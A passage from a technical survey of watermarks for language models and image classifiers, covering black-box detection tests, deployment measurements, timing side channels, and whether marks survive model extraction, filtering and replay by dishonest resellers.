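A tester who suspects a particular kind of watermark can get better results from a test designed for that kind than from these general tests, often without a reference model. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for each of three families of watermarks.

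**Red-green watermarks** favour a secret "green" list of tokens that depends on the last few tokens. To detect one, the tester asks the model to repeat a digit several times and then complete a sentence such as "I bought" with a random fruit from a list of four, varying the digit and the verb between queries. If the model is watermarked, each digit selects its own green list, so the same digit pushes the choice of fruit in the same direction whatever the verb. The digit should have little consistent effect if there is no watermark. The test takes more than 8,000 queries, which would have cost about $2.43 at GPT-4o's prices in November 2024.

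**Fixed-sampling watermarks** take their random numbers from a list, as the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues does. The tester sends one open-ended prompt 1,000 times and counts the different answers. An unmarked model should give 1,000. If the list has N starting points, the expected number is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^1000),

which is about 251 for N = 256 and about 791 for N = 2,048. This test would have cost 28 cents.

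**Cache-augmented watermarks** keep a cache of past contexts and leave a token unmarked if the tokens before it are already in the cache. The tester asks the model to repeat a long random string and then choose between two fruits. Once the string is in the cache, the model's choices come from its true distribution. The tester then repeats the request with the cache cleared and compares the two sets of answers. This takes about 150 queries and would have cost 10 cents.

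In the main experiments, on Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models, the median p-value was at most 0.02 when the test matched the watermark and at least 0.12 otherwise. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no watermark.) The red-green test was less reliable on Qwen2-7B, where it missed the watermark in two of eight settings. None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, which rules out only watermarks that these tests can detect.

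*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents Water-Probe, a single test for many schemes. The tester has the model write a fixed string such as "abcd" before answering, so that a watermark that depends on recent tokens always uses the same secret numbers. The tester compares the answers after two different strings, then repeats this with a second, similar question. If the model is watermarked, changing the string shifts the answers to both questions in similar ways, whereas in an unwatermarked model it should have no consistent effect.

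A second version of the test is for watermarks that use a fixed list of random numbers. The tester prompts the model to begin each answer with several random words, then groups the answers by these openings, because answers with the same opening usually use numbers from the same place in the list. The table gives the average similarity of the shifts across nine models, using 10,000 samples.

| Watermark | First version | Second version |
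|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Red-green (KGW) | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DiPmark | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Fixed list (EXP-Edit) | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Fixed list (ITS-Edit) | 0.03 | 0.73 |

Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free, but it is the easiest to notice because each key distorts the output so strongly. Once the key and the context are fixed, the scheme fully determines the output, while a red-green mark only changes the probabilities. The first version of the test gives stable results with about 1,000 samples, and the second needs at least 10,000. Liu and Sakzad's attack on a pseudorandom code requires far more, at hundreds of millions of responses.

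The owner can make these tests harder by choosing at random among several keys for each response. With eight keys, the second version's score for the red-green mark fell from 0.34 to 0.16, or to 0.07 when the tester asked for five random words instead of three. But the owner's detector became less reliable on paraphrased text. Its F1 score, which combines missed marks and false alarms, fell from 0.843 to 0.696.

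Gloaguen and colleagues tried another defence, in which Aaronson's scheme marks a token only if the preceding tokens were unpredictable enough. Raising the required unpredictability weakened the outsider's test faster than the owner's detector, so some compromise may be possible. They did not measure how well this version survives editing.

### Measurements on watermarks in use

Google DeepMind ran the largest live experiment for its 2024 paper on SynthID-Text. It marked the responses to some Gemini requests and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

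If half the responses carried the mark and 1% of them received a thumbs-up, an experiment of this size could detect a difference of about 0.015 percentage points, with false positive and false negative rates of 5% each. The result is therefore good evidence that the mark did not make users noticeably less satisfied. But each rating concerns one response, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether repeated answers to one prompt became more alike, which could happen with the deployed version of SynthID-Text.

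Queries can reveal the same scheme. When Gloaguen and colleagues applied SynthID-Text to the open model Gemma-7B, their red-green test gave a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs, as long as the length of the repeated digits matched the scheme's context. They found no sign of the watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash's API, which is consistent with Google's statement that it had deployed the watermark on the Gemini website and in the app.

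Benchmark scores are less informative, partly because they depend on how the tester generates the unmarked text. Liu and colleagues had OPT-2.7B continue web passages and used Llama2-7B to measure perplexity. Perplexity was 8.15 without a mark, 11.93 with the red-green mark and 16.63 with EXP-Edit. The EXP-Edit figure is surprising because that mark is distortion-free and should leave average perplexity about the same. The marked and unmarked texts may have used different sampling settings, which could explain the difference. Wang and Shang tested a method closely related to EXP-Edit on LLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B and found perplexity comparable to that of unmarked text, while the red-green mark clearly changed it.

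Task scores can also miss changes in the text. In the Llama audit, Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of services with the difference in their scores on HumanEval, a programming test. The two were only moderately related (R² = 0.39). Some pairs had similar scores but gave very different wrong answers.

### Noise and response times

Two copies of an unmarked model can also give different answers to the same prompt. A server usually processes several requests in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding, as shuffling neurons does, and two nearly tied tokens can swap places. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer may change too. Work by Thinking Machines Lab, cited in the border-input study by Chauvin and colleagues, traced differences between runs to batch size and proposed calculations whose results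 don't depend on it.

The tester therefore has to compare two runs of the baseline before attributing any differences to the watermark. Suppose the watermark changes 0.2% of answers. If repeated runs always gave the same answers, about 1,500 items would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. But if two runs of the baseline disagree on 1% of items, and the watermarked model disagrees with the baseline on 1.2%, the tester needs about 29,400 items to keep the false-positive and false-negative rates at 5% each. Running both versions at the same time, on the same hardware and under similar load, helps the tester avoid mistaking other changes for the watermark's effect.

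Repeated measurements can reveal a consistent change in a model despite noise. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used services that report the probability of each token. These probabilities usually vary between identical requests, but averaging them over many one-token answers was enough to detect a single step of further training.

Response time can give a mark away even when the answers match perfectly. If a check delays every reply by Δ and other causes make response times vary with standard deviation s, a tester who knows the normal average needs about

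n = 10.8 × (s/Δ)²

replies for 5% errors on each side. With s = 10 milliseconds, an ECDSA signature check would show up after about 2,000 replies at the speed that Zhao and colleagues measured, and a MAC check after about 5.8 million. For a small image classifier with a slow signature check, a few replies might be enough.

Running the check alongside the model, as BranchWM does, avoids this delay. Replies to triggers also need careful timing, because an instant prepared reply is conspicuous if ordinary answers take seconds. Watermarks that replace the random numbers can also slow generation. Gloaguen and colleagues cite slow generation as the main obstacle to using the undetectable scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, so a tester who measures response times might notice a watermark that can't be detected from the text.

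## What protection does a lossless watermark give up?

A lossless watermark may give up protection against model extraction, the training of a copy on a model's answers. If a tester can't find any trace of the watermark in ordinary answers, a copy may not be able to learn it from them either. Zhao and colleagues conclude that losslessness rules out any defence against extraction. They argue that a copy can inherit the watermark only if the answers contain a pattern it can learn, and that a thief who had learned this pattern could easily trigger the evidence of ownership. The original model would then be far from lossless.

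The argument is right about branch watermarks, but it doesn't hold for every lossless mark.

### Why a copy leaves the branch behind

Suppose a thief trains a copy on the answers of a service with a branch watermark. Let F be the event that at least one of the thief's requests is a trigger. If F does not happen, the thief receives exactly what the unmarked service would have returned, so neither the training data nor the copy depends on the key. Therefore

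Pr[owner's check succeeds on the copy] ≤ p + Pr[F],

where p is the chance that the check would succeed on a copy of the unmarked model. With a secure MAC, Pr[F] is negligible, so the owner is no better placed than if the original had carried no mark.

The same reasoning applies to any deterministic model whose baseline is the same model without the mark. The thief's data depend on the mark only if the thief sends an input on which the two models differ. A player who sent the same inputs and could also query the baseline would detect the difference just as often. Any chance of the mark reaching the copy is therefore also a distinguishing advantage.

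Ngo and colleagues concede that their signature-based branch does not protect against extraction, and suggest limiting queries or authenticating users. Query limits work poorly against a thief with many accounts. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to three Chinese laboratories averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Copying a small model also takes few queries. In *Class-feature Watermark*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues copied image classifiers for the CIFAR-10 dataset with 25,000 queries.

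### A copy can learn what the thief can't see

Zhao and colleagues assume that a thief can recognise whatever a copy can learn. The classifier whose labels on 128 blurred digits encode the key is a counterexample. It is lossless if the baseline is ordinary training, yet a thief whose queries include the 128 images will copy the labels without seeing anything unusual. Even if the copy reproduces only three quarters of them, it matches the key in 96 places. An unrelated model would match in about 64, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the owner has strong evidence.

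Random outputs leave the owner much more room for a watermark, because the key can influence every token while the text looks ordinary to everyone else. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a mark of this general type, a version of SynthID-Text in which token choices depend on the key and a few preceding words. Anthropic introduced it to comply with European rules on labelling AI-generated text, but any company that trains a model on Claude's answers will also train on the mark.

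Suppose a secure pseudorandom function turns the key and the preceding tokens (the context) into the numbers that pick the next token. A copy can then inherit the mark only in contexts that it met during training. If the function were truly random, the numbers for a context that never occurred in the thief's data would be independent of everything the copy had learned, so the copy could match them only by chance. If the copy did noticeably better with the pseudorandom function, then generating the answers, training the copy and checking its text would together form an efficient test that tells the function from a random one. No such test exists for a secure function.

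This is a problem for the undetectable scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, in which each response gets its own numbers from its unpredictable opening. A copy would carry that mark only where it repeated the opening of a training text. The conclusion of Zhao and colleagues is therefore nearly true of this scheme, though for a different reason.

Pseudorandom codes are more promising in principle, because all codewords under one key satisfy the same hidden parity checks. Adding three codewords bit by bit produces a string that still satisfies the checks slightly more often than chance. With three-bit checks and 10% noise, about 43% of the checks would fail instead of the 50% expected by chance. A program can easily compute this sum, but it is unclear whether a language model trained on marked text would learn to do anything similar.

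### What copies inherited in experiments

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a watermarked teacher model, GLM-4-9b-chat, to write 200,000 question-and-answer pairs and trained smaller Llama models on them. They then had these students continue unrelated web text and tested their output for the teacher's watermark. The table gives the median p-value for a million tokens of the students' text, where a smaller value is stronger evidence of the watermark.

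| Preceding tokens that set the numbers | Red-green mark (KGW) | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10^−25979 | 6 × 10^−4028 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^−2537 | 6 × 10^−887 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^−23 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The mark passes easily to student models when the context is short and disappears when it is long. Students also showed almost no sign of the mark after rare contexts, those that made up less than about one in 20,000 of the contexts in the training data. This is what one would expect if copies inherit the mark only in contexts they have seen.

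None of the marks in the table is lossless. A shorter context makes the same numbers repeat more often, so the settings that were best for catching a copier were also the easiest for a customer to notice.

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful test and found much stronger inheritance at a context of three tokens. Their teacher, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, wrote worked solutions to mathematics problems, and they trained the student, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the good ones. To look for the mark, they fed the same solutions back to the student, recorded its most likely next token at each position and checked whether the key favoured those tokens. They counted each repeated context only once, because the student might be copying a token from earlier in the text.

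All three marks tested passed to the student: Aaronson's scheme (also called Gumbel-max), SynthID-Text and the paper's own TextSeal. For TextSeal the p-value was about 10^−110. The students also learned as much as a control student trained on the unmarked teacher. Their scores on a school mathematics test rose from 64.5% to between 75.2% and 79.9%, while the control reached 75.5%.

This test is powerful because it examines the student on the same marked solutions that the thief trained it on. The owner therefore needs those solutions and detailed access to the student. A provider that has identified fraudulent accounts may have logs of what it sent them, but a thief who keeps the student's weights private can prevent that access.

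Sander and colleagues call all three marks distortion-free, in the weak sense that covers one token at a time. TextSeal improves on Aaronson's scheme by choosing at random between two keys for each token. In this experiment, it uses the second key 10% of the time. Suppose a user asks for a coin flip ten times, with the same context each time. Half the time both keys give the same answer, so all ten flips agree. Otherwise they agree with probability 0.9^10 + 0.1^10, or about 35%. Overall, all ten match about 67% of the time, compared with 0.2% for an unmarked model. A player who says "marked" when they match has an advantage of about 0.67.

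The lost variety can also affect quality. Only 39.8% of the teacher's solutions passed the quality filter with Aaronson's scheme, compared with 47.0% with TextSeal and 48.0% without a watermark. The filter rejected repetitive texts, which Aaronson's scheme is known to produce. In a separate experiment in five languages, people saw no difference in quality between answers with and without TextSeal, but the watermarked answers used about 16% more reasoning tokens on average, and more in every language. Sander and colleagues attribute this to chance. If the increase is real, a customer could detect the watermark by counting tokens.

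Marks in the weights can also pass to a copy. In *MarkTune*, whose watermark is not lossless, Zhao, Wu and Block trained an unmarked Llama2-7B to imitate the output probabilities of a marked one, and the mark was still substantially detectable in the student's text. Few services give customers the full probabilities this requires, and *MarkTune* leaves open whether a smaller student would inherit the mark.

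### Inherited marks are weaker evidence

A copier who expects a watermark can often remove it. Pan and colleagues found that rewriting the training data, or counteracting the learned pattern as the student model generates text, reduced detection to the level of unmarked text. With the second method, the student's benchmark scores were either higher than an untreated student's or no more than 5% lower.

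Mixing sources can weaken a mark without any such effort. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers whose red-green lists were exact opposites, the p-value rose from about 10^−28 to 0.28. Opposite lists are an extreme case, but detection also became steadily harder as they added more teachers with random keys. A laboratory that distils several companies' models may therefore produce a copy that none of those companies can identify.

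An inherited pattern can also cause text to be attributed to the wrong source. *DITTO* (2025) shows that someone who has trained a student on marked text can isolate what the student learned and use it to make an unrelated model's text appear to carry the same mark. A branch watermark avoids this problem because examples of its triggers don't help anyone make new ones.

### Marks built to survive extraction

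Older trigger watermarks often fail to transfer to a copy of the model, even though they are not lossless. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) explains that a student trained on ordinary inputs doesn't learn how the teacher responds to triggers. The remedy is to put the watermark in behavior the student does imitate. For classifiers, that usually means training the model to process triggers and ordinary images in similar ways, so that a student that copies how it handles ordinary images also copies how it handles triggers.

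Xiao and colleagues compared several such schemes on CIFAR-10, where the unmarked model was 93.55% accurate. The "mark rate" is the share of triggers that get the owner's label. The last column gives this rate after someone with the marked model's weights and a little data has tried to remove the mark.

| Scheme | Test accuracy | Mark rate, original | Mark rate, extracted copy | Mark rate, original after removal attempt |
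|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 91.98% | 99.88% | 99.65% | 8.75% |
| MBW | 73.77% | 100% | 10.00% | 4.00% |
| MEA-Defender | 85.93% | 96.50% | 99.20% | 7.64% |
| Blend | 93.55% | 99.85% | 42.96% | 9.80% |
| Class-feature watermark | 93.26% | 100% | 94.00% | 96.67% |

The class-feature watermark, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, seems to offer the best trade-off between protection and accuracy. The owner trains the classifier to put pictures of many kinds of things it was never meant to recognise into a single class, which no ordinary model would do. Two extra training goals make the network represent these pictures much like ordinary ones and keep them close to one another, so the grouping survives when a thief copies the model. Accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by 2.7 points on Imagenette, which has larger pictures.

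The comparison slightly favors the new scheme, the class-feature watermark, because its rate also counts pictures that have moved together to a second class, while the rates for the other schemes count only the owner's exact label. In one example, a removal attempt reduced the exact-label rate from 100% to 19.6%, although the pictures still formed a tight group inside the network. When a thief extracted a copy first and then tried to remove the mark, the rate that includes the second class fell to between 65% and 89%, depending on the dataset and the extraction method.

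A high mark rate doesn't guarantee that the owner can identify a copy, because unmarked models sometimes give the owner's labels too. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most one unmarked model in 20 would be wrongly flagged as a copy. On CIFAR-10, they could identify 80% of distilled copies with EWE and 100% with both MEA-Defender and the class-feature watermark. On the harder CIFAR-100, they could identify none with MEA-Defender. However, Hu and colleagues' copier had only a fifth of the training data, while the MEA-Defender paper tested a copier with all of it.

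Their own scheme, TOPMark, identified every distilled copy on both datasets without reducing test accuracy. Its mark is in the probabilities of lower-ranked classes, so it works best when the thief can see those probabilities. When the thief saw only labels on CIFAR-100, the identification rate fell to 55%, but the copy's accuracy was also only 52.5%, compared with 75.6% for the original.

### Copying from scores alone

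Some copiers never train on the original model's text. Instead, the student model writes its own answers, the stronger original model scores each one, and the student learns to write answers that score well. A watermark in the original's text can't reach the student this way, because the student receives only scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) puts the watermark in the scores instead. The scores secretly depend on certain harmless habits, such as using one style of quotation mark or solving a type of problem in one way. An answer that is good enough gains 5% of the scale if it shows the chosen habit and loses 5% if it shows the opposite one.

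The mark never reorders two answers whose honest scores differ by more than 10% of the scale, so it can change only close decisions. When the mark used one habit at a time, students of the marked scorer adopted the preferred option 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students of an unmarked scorer. Their accuracy changed by −0.3 to +2.1 points. In two settings, Li and colleagues identified all eight marked students and flagged none of 40 unmarked models from other families.

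The mark affects users very little, but it isn't lossless. A player could detect the difference by submitting the same answer once with each style of quotation mark and comparing the scores with the unmarked scorer's. *Asking Back* (2026) allows a more visible change. The provider uses standing instructions to give the teacher deliberate conversational habits, which students pick up.

### Altering a few ordinary answers

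Zhao and colleagues, drawing on work by Szyller and colleagues, suggest a compromise in which the service watermarks a random selection of ordinary answers and accepts some loss of performance. The selection should depend on the key and the input, since a thief could otherwise find the altered answers by asking each question twice.

Suppose a classifier gives a wrong label to 0.5% of inputs. A thief who sends 25,000 different inputs collects about 125 wrong labels and trains the copy on them. If the copy reproduces half of them, the owner will find about 62 matches. A competing model that is 94% accurate on these inputs would match on fewer than eight on average. But honest customers also get one wrong answer in every 200. A customer who knew the old answers would have a 95% chance of noticing a change within 600 requests.

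Altering fewer answers does less harm but also leaves less evidence. If the share of altered answers is small enough for the watermark to be lossless, a thief limited to polynomially many requests will almost certainly collect none of them.

A language model could do better by favouring certain words in the selected replies, so that customers still get useful answers. The hidden evidence that Zhao and colleagues designed for triggers would not work for this as published, because it divides the vocabulary differently for each trigger and leaves a copy with no common pattern to learn. The owner would need a repeating pattern, which outsiders could also look for.

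### Deletion, filtering and replay

Even without extraction, anyone who controls the serving code can delete a branch, and a thief who takes only the weights never gets it. Zhao and colleagues reply that their protocol is for outside companies that reach the model through its API, and that dishonest staff are a separate problem. That is a fair answer for resellers, but the threat model of Ngo and colleagues is harder to defend because it includes thieves who obtain the model through malware or an insider. They count it as a strength that their watermark is independent of the network's weights, so further training cannot damage it, but this independence also lets a thief discard the watermark without harming the network.

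**Filtering.** A dishonest reseller can inspect requests before passing them on. The simple triggers are easy to spot, and a program that recognises machine-written text may flag even the concealed ones. Zhao and colleagues answer that such programs make mistakes, so a reseller who refused every suspicious request would turn away many paying customers.

But the reseller can send suspicious requests to a different model instead of refusing them, as Zhao and colleagues themselves describe. A reseller who hides its use of model A can pass them to a cheap substitute, and one who falsely advertises A can pass them to the real A. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, the first reseller gives 1% of its customers a poorer answer and the second pays for A on 1% of its traffic. Neither seems enough to deter them. In the second case the owner receives genuine evidence, so better cryptography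 wouldn't help. The owner's best defence is to make triggers that resemble the service's normal traffic.

A reseller can also disable triggers by altering every request. Zhao and colleagues argue that tampering with inputs would make the service unpredictable. That is true of heavy rewriting, but many honest applications add their own instructions before a customer's message. If the detector treats those instructions as part of the prompt, the tag no longer matches, so the service would have to check the customer's message separately.

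A company that has recorded the evidence from earlier tests might replay it, by finding an old trigger that resembles a new one and returning the old evidence. This always works against the simple version, because the evidence is the same sentence every time. Zhao and colleagues propose including the time in the evidence, or deriving the key for the evidence from the trigger's tag, as their concealed version does. Old evidence then fails the check for a new trigger. This works well against replay as long as the owner never sends the same trigger twice, but it doesn't stop a reseller from forwarding a new trigger to the real model.

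### When is a small loss worth accepting?

The strongest practical reason to demand losslessness is that the owner doesn't have to repeat tests of accuracy, bias or safety through the API, because the watermark cannot noticeably change their results. Losslessness also protects customers who have built products on the model, even for uses the owner never thought to test.

A measured loss comes with no such assurance. The class-feature watermark's loss of 0.3 points is in average accuracy on one dataset, and the loss was nine times as large on another. The same scheme can also perform differently for different research teams. MEA-Defender's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.9% when Xiao and colleagues trained it and 76.9% when Hu and colleagues did.

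Inherited marks also usually give weaker evidence. Li and colleagues rank a suspect model against models that never received the marked scores. With M such models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so the owner needs at least 100 of them to get below 1%. That may be practical for small classifiers but not for large language models. By contrast, an unrelated service would almost never answer a fresh trigger with the owner's evidence.

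Still, strong evidence about resellers doesn't much help an owner whose main worry is distillation. That owner would do better to accept a small loss, especially in a chatbot, where repeated answers may become less varied but no less correct. Anthropic reports that its watermark had no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. If the "few words" of context it uses are few enough, student models trained on its output may inherit the mark too. A loss is harder to justify in a medical classifier, where a mark that student models can learn may cause wrong labels.

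An owner worried about theft of the weights needs a mark in the network itself. Reordering the neurons is enough to catch somewho leaks a file without trying to hide its origin. To catch a more careful thief, the owner needs a mark that changes the model's behaviour, and then has to measure its effect on performance.

An owner who faces several of these threats can combine marks under independent keys. If each mark is lossless, the combination is too, because a player's advantage against both is at most the sum of the limits for each. If one mark is not lossless, customers get the performance loss it causes, but the branch still provides its own evidence against resellers.
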